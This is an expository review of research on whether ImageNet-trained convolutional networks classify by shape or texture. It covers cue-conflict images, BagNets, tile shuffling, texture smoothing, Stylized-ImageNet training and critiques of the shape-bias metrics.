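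The set contains five images for every pairing of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same category, so 1,200 images contain a conflict between the two.

Ten people saw all 1,280 images. In each trial, they saw a small square to fix their gaze, then the image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200. The researchers added the noise to limit feedback within the visual system, since the networks have none. People then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them to choose the category they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer. To compare the networks with people, the researchers mapped ImageNet labels to the same 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

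Five control experiments used images without conflicting cues. People and networks recognised nearly all the object photographs and textures, though the researchers had chosen both sets to be ones the networks would recognise. Both did equally well on greyscale versions of the object photographs. Networks had lost accuracy when Kubilius and colleagues removed colour from drawings, so they may depend less on colour when they have a photograph's other cues. The networks were much less accurate than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on edge drawings.

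Geirhos and colleagues recognised that the networks might have failed on silhouettes and edges simply because such images were unfamiliar. They used style transfer because its images have statistics closer to those of photographs. That is a fair reason, but an image of a cat covered in elephant skin, on a background of elephant skin, is also unfamiliar.

### People answered by shape, networks mostly by texture

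The researchers counted how many answers matched the shape's category and how many matched the texture's, then calculated

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{shape}}{n_{shape} + n_{texture}}$$

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks favoured texture, although AlexNet came fairly close to an even split. Results were similar for a much deeper network, a wider one, a compressed one, and one trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. However, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% after training on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so the preference for texture is not built into the architecture.

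### Answers that match neither cue

The formula leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two imaginary networks.

| | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 8% | 2% | 90% | 80% |
| Network B | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Network A recognises almost nothing in these images, while network B recognises one cue or the other every time. Their scores are identical.

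For the same reason, a network's shape bias can rise without the network getting better at using shape. Kim and colleagues gradually reduced the number of bits used to store each weight in several ResNets, from 32 to 2. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet fell, but their shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. On separate tests of shape and texture, the networks became worse at recognising both.

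Geirhos and colleagues discarded answers that matched neither cue, but they plotted the share of images for which an answer matched either one, and noted that many images seemed hard for both people and networks. Comparisons that report only the ratio don't show how many answers were discarded, which can be a large share. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the first choice matched the shape for 4% of images on average and the texture for 21%. About three-quarters of the answers matched neither, much as with Baker and colleagues' silhouettes.

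### Contours in the texture and texture in the background

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture in these images also includes colour, pieces of contour and parts of silhouettes. In one of their examples, the shape is a boat and the texture comes from chairs, so a network that answers "chair" might have recognised part of a chair.

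Geirhos and colleagues had partly conceded this in their definition of texture. They counted a region as texture if its statistics were the same throughout, and acknowledged that such a region could contain local shapes, such as each bottle in a crowd of bottles. The networks still differed from people, who mostly answered by the larger form, but a network that used only small pieces of contour, as Baker and colleagues' local contour hypothesis proposes, could also have scored as strongly biased towards texture.

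Kim and colleagues looked for such leakage by comparing networks' accuracy across categories. Accuracy on the shape in cue-conflict images correlated mainly with accuracy on edge drawings, and not with accuracy on silhouettes. Accuracy on the texture also correlated with accuracy on pure shape images. This suggests leakage, but some categories may be easier than others whatever the cue, which would produce a correlation without leakage.

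Burgert and colleagues also object that style transfer covers the whole image with texture, including the background, whereas the shape appears only once. Convolutional networks combine evidence from many positions, so this may favour texture. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, had already tested the idea by fading the background to white in six steps, until only a textured silhouette remained.

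Their procedure resembled the dax task for children. Each trial had a reference image, a second image with the same shape and a third with the same texture. They recorded the activity each image produced in a network's next-to-last layer. If the activity for the reference was closer to that for the shape match, they counted the trial as a choice for shape, and otherwise as a choice for texture, so no trials were left out. ResNet-50 chose shape in only 2% of trials with the full background, but in slightly more than half when the background was white. Every other network they tested also chose shape more often with the white background. The pattern was very similar when they used Geirhos and colleagues' classification procedure on the networks trained with labels.

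Besides the white background, overlapping pixels could explain why the networks chose shape, because the reference and its shape match had exactly the same outline in the same place. Even an untrained ResNet-50 showed a fairly strong preference for shape. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore shrank the objects and moved them to random positions, and all the networks still chose shape more often than chance. However, two images counted as having the same shape only if they came from the same photograph, so the networks had to find the same outline again rather than recognise two different cats as cats.

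They also tried 16 simple invented shapes filled with 16 photographed textures. Shape bias was lower overall with these images. In most networks it fell as the shapes grew larger, and some networks became biased towards texture. This may be because a larger object shows a larger and more detailed patch of its texture, as Tartaglini and colleagues suggest for their earlier images.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested images without a textured background. In a control experiment with 32 people, they filled object silhouettes with textures and placed them on white. People still favoured shape, and the networks' texture bias was weaker than before. This fits Burgert and colleagues' objection, although the texture bias did not vanish as it did for Tartaglini and colleagues. The difference may come from how the two groups made their silhouettes. Filling a silhouette with part of another picture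 erases the object's inner features and can add recognisable features of a different object. Tartaglini and colleagues only covered the background of the style-transfer images, so the inner features remained.

The background seems to explain much of the networks' low scores. It cannot be the only reason for the gap between networks and people, because people saw the same backgrounds and still answered by shape. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the networks may have trouble separating an object from its background. If so, the cue-conflict images test that ability as well as the preference between shape and texture.

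### What people could see in the images

The human score may also be skewed, because people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects. Tartaglini and colleagues suggested that these outlines could have nudged people towards shape, especially when they saw both cues and were unsure which one to report. Burgert and colleagues later made the same objection.

In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told ten more people to ignore the shape and click on the texture's category. These people still showed a substantial shape bias, and their median response time was 942 milliseconds, compared with 828 under neutral instructions. The researchers concluded that people find it extremely difficult to ignore shape. They may be right, but the control used the same icons, so it cannot rule out an effect of the icons. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with written names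 in a separate experiment, but its images contained no conflicting cues, so it doesn't settle whether the icons contributed to the shape bias.

People may also have been unable to recognise many of the textures. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They were right about the shape 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. The researchers also measured how far people agreed with one another, using Fleiss' kappa:

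$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the proportion of pairs of answers that agree and $P_e$ is the proportion expected to agree by chance, so a kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If all 16 categories were equally common among the answers, $P_e$ would be 1/16, and a kappa of 0.29 would mean that two people gave the same answer for a texture about a third of the time.

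Poor recognition of texture could by itself produce a sizeable shape bias. A hypothetical person with no preference for either cue might recognise the shape in 78% of images and, independently, the texture in 42%. They would then recognise only the shape in 45.2% of images, only the texture in 9.2%, and both in 32.8%. If they reported whichever cue they recognised and picked at random when they recognised both, their shape bias would be (45.2 + 16.4) / 87.2, or about 71%.

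That is well short of 95.9%, so people probably prefer shape in these images. The comparison is rough, because Kim and colleagues ran their survey online rather than in a laboratory with brief, timed images. The networks may also have had an advantage with texture, since Geirhos and colleagues kept only textures that all four networks recognised. But five people in the original study recognised nearly all of these textures when shown them alone, so any difficulty people had with them probably arose when style transfer combined them with another object's shape.

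### Sixteen answers or a thousand

Kim and colleagues also object to limiting the answers to a few categories. Suppose a network's top three labels for an image are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog". If only cats and dogs count, the test records "cat", although the network's first choice, "rabbit", was wrong. One reasonable reply is that people in the original experiment also had only 16 options, so a network that could answer "indri" would face a harder task than the people it is compared with.

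The restriction matters less than one might expect for the shape bias itself, at least for the networks that appear in both studies.

| Network | Shape bias in Geirhos and colleagues | Kim and colleagues, restricted labels | Kim and colleagues, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 26.4% | 20.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 9.9% |

Correcting the fault by allowing all the labels lowered each network's shape bias, which made the preference for texture look stronger. Kim and colleagues also report that restricting the labels raised average accuracy from 4% to 20% for shape and from 21% to 30% for texture. Those averages are hard to reconcile with their scores for individual networks, which show a much smaller shift towards shape.

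AlexNet's score varied more between the two studies than between the two sets of labels. The most likely reason is that the researchers used separately trained copies of the network. Ritter and colleagues had found that copies of one architecture can differ in shape bias even when they are equally accurate.

### Separate images for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues built a replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, from 6,000 images in 20 categories. They chose ten categories that people identify mainly by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten that people identify mainly by texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. To make a shape image, they cut the object out of its background, blurred its interior to suppress texture and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cropped patches from inside the object and rearranged them so that no outline remained.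 People agreed far more on these images, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

The scoring takes account of how highly a network ranks the correct label among all its labels. If $r_n$ is the correct label's rank for image $n$, the network's sensitivity to a cue is the average reciprocal rank over the $N$ images that show that cue:

$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_n}$$

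First place scores 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. Dropping from first to second lowers the score by 0.5, while dropping from second to hundredth lowers it by 0.49, so the score depends mostly on the top few places. Kim and colleagues then define texture preference as $S_{texture} / (S_{shape} + S_{texture})$.

The reported texture preference for a standard ResNet-50 is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original cue-conflict images. The listed sensitivities, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give a preference of 0.50 instead. Either figure means that the network did about equally well on the two kinds of image.

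The separate sensitivities are an improvement because they would distinguish network A from network B. They also reveal cases in which a high shape bias is misleading. One network, trained to resist adversarial examples, had a shape bias of 74% on the cue-conflict images but a shape sensitivity of 0.43, lower than that of the standard ResNet-50.

Shape sensitivity also varies as expected in networks with small receptive fields. BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 that can respond only to small patches of an image, had a shape sensitivity of 0.05 with patches 9 pixels wide and 0.24 with patches 33 pixels wide. Their texture sensitivity was at least 0.72 in both cases. Recognising these contours therefore seems to require a larger view of the image than recognising the textures does. However, the contours contain both local and global shape, so high shape sensitivity does not show that a network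 uses an object's overall form.

Kim and colleagues' results for outlines are very different from those of Baker and colleagues. VGG-19's first choice was wrong for all 40 of Baker and colleagues' outline drawings, but its shape sensitivity in Kim and colleagues' study was 0.61. Kim and colleagues' images include inner as well as outer contours, and they chose categories that have distinctive shapes and that networks can recognise. A network's success on outlines evidently depends a great deal on which objects and lines the images show.

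That dependence also limits what one can conclude from 0.49. With less distinctive textures or more distinctive shapes, the same network would have had a lower texture preference. When Kim and colleagues tried categories without a clearly dominant cue, the benchmark no longer showed the expected effect of training methods designed to increase reliance on shape. That effect had been their main check on the benchmark, and the check assumes that the training methods work as intended.

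More importantly, the shape and texture images in REFINED-BIAS are separate and come from different categories, so the two cues never conflict. The score compares how well a network recognises contours with how well it recognises textures, not which cue decides the answer when the two disagree. A network can recognise both equally well and still classify by texture when they conflict, so a texture score of 0.49 on separate images is compatible with a texture preference of 0.77 on images that contain both.

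### What follows from a preference score

The trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22%, meaning that when it assigned one of these images to either the shape's or the texture's category, it chose the texture's about three and a half times as often. The texture in these images includes colour and pieces of contour, and it also covers the background. The result therefore does not show that the network relies more on surfaces than on contours, or that it would make the same choice if the texture stayed inside the object.

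If one network has a higher shape bias than another, it may be better at recognising shape or worse at recognising texture, and the separate counts of shape and texture answers are needed to tell which. The gap in shape bias between people and networks is large and persists when the background is white, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of any one feature of the images. But its size is an imperfect measure of how differently people and networks process images, because the people may have recognised fewer of the textures, and they answered using icons that showed shapes.

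A preference for texture also does not show how heavily a network relies on it. Burgert and colleagues point out that when two cues conflict, a network may follow one because it is more conspicuous, not because it is a better guide to the label.

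## Removing shape or texture and measuring the loss of accuracy

Experimenters usually measure a network's reliance on a cue by altering the images. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, instead built networks that cannot respond to global shape and trained them on ordinary photographs.

### Networks that respond only to small patches

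These networks, called BagNets, are versions of ResNet-50 in which most of the 3×3 filters have become 1×1 filters. A 1×1 filter does not widen the receptive field, so a unit in the last convolutional layer responds to a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. For each patch, the network calculates 2,048 features and converts them into a score for every class. It then averages each class's scores over all positions:

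$$\ell_c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{p=1}^{N} \mathbf{w}_c \cdot \mathbf{f}(x_p)$$

In this formula, $x_p$ is the patch at position $p$, $\mathbf{f}(x_p)$ is the list of its features, $\mathbf{w}_c$ holds the weights for class $c$, and $N$ is the number of patches.

The average does not depend on how the patches are arranged. A patch with a beak might add 8 to the sum for "flamingo", whether the beak is on a head or in a corner of the sky. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of one would. Arrangement still matters within a patch, so BagNet-33, which uses 33-pixel patches, can use the shape of a beak or an eye.

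BagNets reached a top-5 accuracy on ImageNet of 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet, and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches, which each cover about 2% of the image. Older classifiers that counted local features had reached at most 75%.

Because each patch contributes separately, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches counted most. The evidence for "tench", a large fish, often came from fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Typewriter keys counted as evidence for handheld computers.

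BagNets get most ImageNet labels right without any information about how an object's parts fit together, so high accuracy on ImageNet is not evidence that a network uses global shape. But BagNets are restricted to local evidence and ResNet-50 is not, so the success of BagNets does not show that ordinary networks work the same way.

### How much ordinary networks resemble BagNets

Brendel and Bethge compared VGG-16 with BagNets in several ways. VGG-16's class scores had a correlation of 0.70 with those of BagNet-9, 0.79 with BagNet-17 and 0.88 with BagNet-33. They treated these correlations as only a first hint of similarity. Any two accurate networks will agree to some extent.

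A better test uses the fact that evidence in a BagNet adds up. Suppose hiding a wheel lowers the score for "bicycle" by 3 and hiding the saddle lowers it by 1. If the two are far enough apart, hiding both must lower it by 4. A network that also used the wheel's position relative to the saddle would lose that evidence when either was hidden, so the two separate losses would add up to more than the joint loss. Brendel and Bethge hid regularly spaced squares that together covered about a quarter of each image, first one at a time and then all at once. VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks departed further from simple addition.

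Hiding the 100 squares, each 8 pixels wide, that BagNet-17 scored as most important lowered ResNet-50's average probability for its original first choice to 0.26. When four standard methods for finding important pixels chose the squares instead, the best of them lowered it only to 0.38, even though those methods had full access to ResNet-50. The two networks evidently depend on the same places in an image. This doesn't show how ResNet-50 combines the information from those places, because a network that used the arrangement of an animal's eyes and legs would also fail if they were hidden.

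Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with the texture synthesis method of Gatys and colleagues. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled images much harder to recognise. This comparison favours VGG-16, because the method builds images to reproduce the statistics of a VGG network's activity. The method does not work for ResNets and DenseNets, for reasons that are not fully understood.

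There is fairly good evidence that VGG-16 works roughly like a BagNet. The evidence is weaker for ResNet-50 and other deeper networks, which Brendel and Bethge themselves thought might use larger spatial relationships.

### Photographs with one cue suppressed

Burgert and colleagues removed cues from photographs without adding conflicting ones. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of square tiles and shuffled them, using a 3×3 grid for global shape and a 6×6 grid for local shape. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving little weight to those of a very different colour. This smooths fur or brickwork but leaves strong edges fairly sharp. To remove colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale.

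The test set contained 50 photographs in each of 16 categories. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose the validation images that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and added some by hand for aeroplanes, knives and ovens. Twenty people took part. Each person saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. They chose from 16 written category names or clicked "not clear". For the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet labels in a category and counted an answer as correct only if the total exceeded 0.5.

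They checked the texture and shape filters on 800 photographs. They measured texture by the variation in brightness within small windows and the amount of fine detail, and shape by comparing edges and brightness gradients with those in the original photograph. On a scale where the original scores 1, the bilateral filter left texture at 0.52 and shape at 0.80. Cutting the photograph into a 6×6 grid and shuffling the pieces left texture at 1.00 and shape at 0.18.

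The results below show retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered photographs divided by accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network. CLIP's image network is a vision transformer, which compares patches across the whole image instead of applying small filters. It was trained on 400 million images paired with text.

| | 3×3 shuffling | 6×6 shuffling | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
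|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Fine shuffling reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by far the most. Burgert and colleagues concluded that the network relies mainly on local shape and that convolutional networks have no inherent bias towards texture. Fine shuffling also reduced people's accuracy the most, but they lost only 24% of their accuracy, compared with 72% for ResNet-50.

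ResNet-50 kept 62% when trained with a modern recipe that used more passes through the data and more heavily altered training images, so its design does not make the collapse inevitable. Newer recipes did not help every network, though, as EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 show.

CLIP's results were closest to people's. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from text encourages more human-like vision, but text can explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage over the standard ResNet-50. DeiT and Swin, two transformers in the same study that were trained on images with ordinary labels, kept 73% and 71% of their accuracy under 6×6 shuffling.

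The 0.5 threshold made the networks look somewhat more fragile. When Burgert and colleagues accepted whichever category had the highest total, scores under 6×6 shuffling rose from 28% to 36% for the standard ResNet-50 and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXt V2, a later version of ConvNeXt. The order of the conditions stayed the same for these networks.

### Why a finer grid does so much damage

ResNet-50 loses most of its accuracy when images are cut into a 6×6 grid and the tiles are shuffled. On a 224-pixel image, each tile is about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than the patches BagNet-33 does well with, so ResNet-50 would probably cope with the shuffling if it worked in a similar way.

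Counting the patches that the cuts leave intact explains much of the puzzle. A BagNet takes overlapping patches from across the image, not one per tile, and most of them would straddle a border between tiles. A 33-pixel patch fits inside a 37-pixel tile in only 5 horizontal positions. Six tiles give 30 such positions, out of 192 in the whole image, and the same is true vertically. The share of intact patches is therefore (30/192)², or 2.4%. The same calculation for other patch widths and for a 3×3 grid, with tiles of 74 pixels, gives the following shares.

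| Patch width | Intact after 3×3 shuffling | Intact after 6×6 shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 84% | 65% |
| 17 pixels | 70% | 37% |
| 33 pixels | 43% | 2% |

A network that used only local features about 33 pixels wide could therefore stay accurate with a 3×3 grid and lose most of its accuracy with a 6×6 grid. The standard ResNet-50 showed this pattern. The calculation cannot predict the exact loss, because patches that straddle a border still contain some useful detail. Testing BagNets would have been a good way to measure it, but Burgert and colleagues did not include them.

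Shuffling also adds a sharp straight edge to the straddling patches, where two unrelated tiles meet. To see how much these edges matter, Burgert and colleagues copied two-pixel-wide grid lines from the shuffled images onto the unshuffled photographs.

| | 4×4, lines only | 4×4, shuffled | 8×8, lines only | 8×8, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 81% | 55% | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 84% | 55% | 34% |
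| ConvNeXt V2 | 96% | 86% | 91% | 35% |

They concluded correctly that the artificial edges alone do not explain the loss. But at 8×8, the lines reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by nearly half even with every tile in its place. Some of that drop may come from a loss of local shape, because the lines also interrupt the object's contours.

Burgert and colleagues' check on the filters could not have revealed this problem, because they capped both texture measures at 1. A shuffled image whose new edges gave it much more fine detail than the original would still score 1.00.

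Training may also affect how well a network copes with the artificial edges. Four of the convolutional networks were trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another, and they kept 44% to 65% of their accuracy under 6×6 shuffling. The four trained without it kept 22% to 42%. The networks' training differed in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that a network may do better simply because its training images resembled the altered test images.

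At least for easy categories, "severe information loss", the explanation given in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), can't fully explain poor performance on 8×8 grids. In *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently*, Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2022) trained a separate ResNet-50 for each tile size, on shuffled photographs 320 pixels wide from ten unrelated ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 86.8% with 40-pixel tiles and 85.0% with 20-pixel tiles, compared with 86.2% for a network trained and tested on intact photographs. The small tiles evidently contained enough information to tell these ten classes apart. An ordinary network probably fails on shuffled images largely because it wasn't trained on them.

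Networks also differ greatly in how well they classify shuffled images. *RANDOM MASK* (2020) reported that an ordinary ResNet-18 fell from 99.58% to 82.66% and then 17.56% as the grid became finer. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) found that shuffled images are almost trivial for some architectures and very hard for others, including VGG networks. Yet Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16 was the network most like a BagNet. If losing accuracy on shuffled tiles meant that a network relied on their arrangement, VGG networks should have been among the least affected. The losses seem more likely to come from damage to local features and sensitivity to artificial edges.

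### What fine shuffling removes

Researchers have interpreted shuffling in different ways. *Defective Convolutional Networks* (2019) treats it as destroying shape and preserving texture, so a network that relies less on texture should do worse on shuffled images. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) describes finer grids as disturbing global shape more. Burgert and colleagues say that a 6×6 grid suppresses local shape.

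All of these descriptions are partly true. A 6×6 grid breaks up the overall form more thoroughly than a 3×3 grid, and it also cuts through handles, ears and wheels. It can damage texture too. A giraffe's markings, for example, repeat over a large area, and a 37-pixel tile may contain only one or two of them. The measures of texture would probably not detect this damage, because one uses 11-pixel windows and the other counts only fine detail.

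The case for local shape depends on comparing the two grids. Moving from a 3×3 to a 6×6 grid lowered the standard ResNet-50's retained accuracy from 83% to 28%. Since the 3×3 grid had already broken up the overall form, most of the extra loss probably comes from features that fit inside a 75-pixel tile but not a 37-pixel one. Many of those features must be parts of objects. Coarse textures and the additional artificial edges could also account for some of the loss.

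### Shuffled photographs and scrambled silhouettes

People kept 97% of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues divided photographs into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the tiles. In a test by Malik and colleagues, people made no errors when the tiles were 80 pixels or larger in 320-pixel photographs, though the test used only three images for each tile size. But when Baker and colleagues rearranged the parts of silhouettes and showed them for one second, people named only about 28% of them.

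The simplest explanation is that a tile from a photograph shows much more than a tile from a silhouette. In a 3×3 grid, each tile covers a ninth of the image and might contain a dog's whole face, with its eyes, nose and fur. In a silhouette, the same tile would be a black shape with one or two ears. People are good at recognising an object from a distinctive part, and scrambled silhouettes contain few such parts.

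The tasks also differed. Burgert and colleagues' participants chose from 16 names and Malik and colleagues' from ten, while Baker and colleagues' students had to come up with the name themselves. Someone choosing from a list can spot a keyboard's keys in one tile, pick "keyboard" and ignore the other tiles.

People use global shape, since they recognise silhouettes with jagged edges almost perfectly. Yet they lose hardly any accuracy on coarsely shuffled photographs, because the parts are enough to identify the object. A network's good performance on the same photographs is therefore weak evidence that it cannot use global shape, and shows only that it doesn't need global shape to classify them.

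### Comparing equal amounts of damage

Burgert and colleagues' two main filters differed greatly in strength. By their own measures, the bilateral filter left about half the texture, while 6×6 shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. ResNet-50 might have lost more accuracy from shuffling simply because shuffling removed more of the cue it targeted. Burgert and colleagues accept that their filters cannot eliminate a cue, only reduce it, but they did not try to make the two filters equally strong.

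*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that existing measures of shape do not reliably indicate how badly an image has been damaged. Moving a whole photograph five pixels to the side substantially lowers its scores on these measures, although the object remains just as recognisable.

Their own measure asks how well the categories separate after a filter has altered the images. They described each image with a fixed set of hand-designed features, then calculated how far apart the category averages were ($S_B$) and how widely the images in each category were spread ($S_W$). The separability is $J = S_B / S_W$, and the damage is

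$$SDI = 1 - \frac{J_{altered}}{J_{clean}}$$

If separability falls from 4 to 1, for example, the damage is 0.75. Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape with a warping filter, each at many strengths, and compared accuracy at similar levels of damage. The warp bends the image smoothly, so it avoids the artificial edges created by shuffling tiles. All five convolutional networks they tested, including a ResNet-50, lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. The researchers concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

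They present the matching as a correction for unequal damage, but the change of filters may matter more. Before matching, they had tested each filter at one typical strength, and four of the five networks (all but EfficientNet) already lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping. So even without the correction, their filters mostly gave the opposite result to Burgert and colleagues' filters.

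The new filters also affect shape to different degrees. Blur weakens contours as well as surface texture. In Burgert and colleagues' check, Gaussian blur preserved 0.66 of the shape, compared with 0.80 for the bilateral filter. Warping bends contours but keeps neighbouring parts next to each other, so a warped dog still has a recognisable head on its body. A network that relied mainly on small contours could plausibly lose more accuracy from blur than from warping.

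The measure of damage also has a problem. Jiang and colleagues used up to 512 features of just 800 images to find the directions that best separate the categories, then calculated the clean separability from the same 800 images. With so many features and so few images, some of the apparent separation is bound to be accidental. Almost any alteration would disturb that part, whether or not the alteration removed information about the category. Three other measures of separability gave broadly similar trends, but that does not solve the problem if they used the same features and images.

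Jiang and colleagues say that their conclusions depend on the filters, networks, images and features they chose. Burgert and colleagues' results also depend on such choices. For now, whether local shape ranks above texture seems to depend on how they are removed. Colour mattered less in both studies, and in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, converting images to greyscale reduced every network's accuracy the least.

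### Confident images and the full thousand classes

Choosing photographs by a ResNet-50's confidence could also have made texture seem less important. A photograph that the network classifies with high confidence probably contains several good cues, so removing one may not change the network's answer. Removing texture might change the answer more often for less typical photographs, which may have fewer other cues.

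Burgert and colleagues' results for all 1,000 ImageNet classes fit this suspicion. Without texture, the standard ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy per class, compared with 80% on the chosen photographs. The larger number of classes could also explain the difference, since telling two dog breeds apart may require a closer look at the coat than telling a dog from a car. Either way, a network that loses more than a third of its accuracy without texture relies quite heavily on texture.

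Fine shuffling was still worse, leaving an average of 24%, and did more damage than smoothing in 88% of classes. Accuracy fell unusually little for classes such as corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall, which are recognisable from almost any patch.

### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on medical and satellite images to see whether reliance depends on the task. Guessing gives a higher score when there are fewer classes, so they rescaled the results:

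$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{altered} - A_{chance}}{A_{original} - A_{chance}}$$

If chance is 10%, the original accuracy 90% and the accuracy on altered images 50%, the relative accuracy is 40/80, or 0.5.

Shuffling reduced accuracy less in both fields than it did with everyday photographs. In medical images, removing colour usually reduced accuracy a great deal, the exception being chest X-rays, which have no colour. Colour also helps doctors examine skin and stained tissue. Smoothing reduced accuracy moderately on images of tissue and blood cells but only slightly on images of skin and retinas.

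Smoothing substantially lowered accuracy on all five collections of satellite images, and greyscale conversion also lowered it noticeably. Many satellite categories, such as fields and residential areas, are surface patterns with no characteristic outline. However, a filter that smooths a dog's fur could blur whole houses together in a satellite image, so some of the "texture" it removes may be the shape of small objects.

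Satellite-image networks pretrained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less accuracy than those without pretraining when the researchers removed texture or colour, and up to 7% more when they disrupted shape. All the networks were ResNet-50s, so the cues a network uses are not fixed by its architecture but depend on which ones predict the labels in its training data.

### Local shape against texture and global shape

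"Local shape, not texture" contradicts the claim that convolutional networks classify mainly by texture. The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy on the 16 categories when surface patterns were smoothed, and it should have lost more if it depended mainly on those patterns. The contradiction is weaker than it seems, partly because smoothing left about half the texture, and partly because Burgert and colleagues count as local shape some of what Geirhos and colleagues counted as texture, such as small repeated shapes.

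The same result fits Baker and colleagues' claim that networks make little use of global shape, since their local contour hypothesis is that networks use local shape. The standard ResNet-50 lost only 17% of its accuracy when images were shuffled in a 3×3 grid, which breaks up an object's overall form. Even that loss may overstate the importance of overall form, because the network lost 19% from the lines of a 4×4 grid alone, with nothing moved.

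Someone can reject the texture claim and still think that global shape plays little part in how these networks classify photographs. It is harder to tell whether the networks could use global shape if they had to. The parts alone are enough to classify most photographs, so testing this requires images for which they are not enough.

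## How training data and training methods change cue use

To test whether networks favour texture because ordinary photographs reward it, Geirhos and colleagues altered the training photographs so that surfaces no longer helped.

### Repainting ImageNet

Stylized-ImageNet contains one repainted copy of every ImageNet photograph, each in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. One photograph of a lemur might get the brushwork of a seascape and another the colours of a portrait. Each lemur's outline mostly survives, but its surface no longer predicts the label.

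The method behind the cue-conflict images adjusts pixels step by step, which would have taken far too long for a whole training set. Geirhos and colleagues used a faster method, adaptive instance normalisation, which passes the photograph through a network and rescales the map that each filter produces. If a map has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the same filter's map for the painting has mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$, each value $x$ becomes

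$$x' = \sigma_s \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu_s$$

For example, a map with the values 0, 0, 2, 2 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the painting's map has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, the values become 2, 2, 8, 8. The high values stay in the same positions, which preserves the layout, but the mean and standard deviation now match the painting's. Another network then turns the rescaled maps back into an image. The training images and the cue-conflict images were made with different methods, so a network could not do well on the test just by learning the quirks of one method.

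This training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, close to the human score in many categories. To check that texture was no longer useful, Geirhos and colleagues also trained BagNets, which respond only to small patches, on the repainted images. The table gives top-5 accuracy.

| Network | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained on photographs, tested on repainted images | Trained and tested on repainted images | Trained on repainted images, tested on photographs |
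|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
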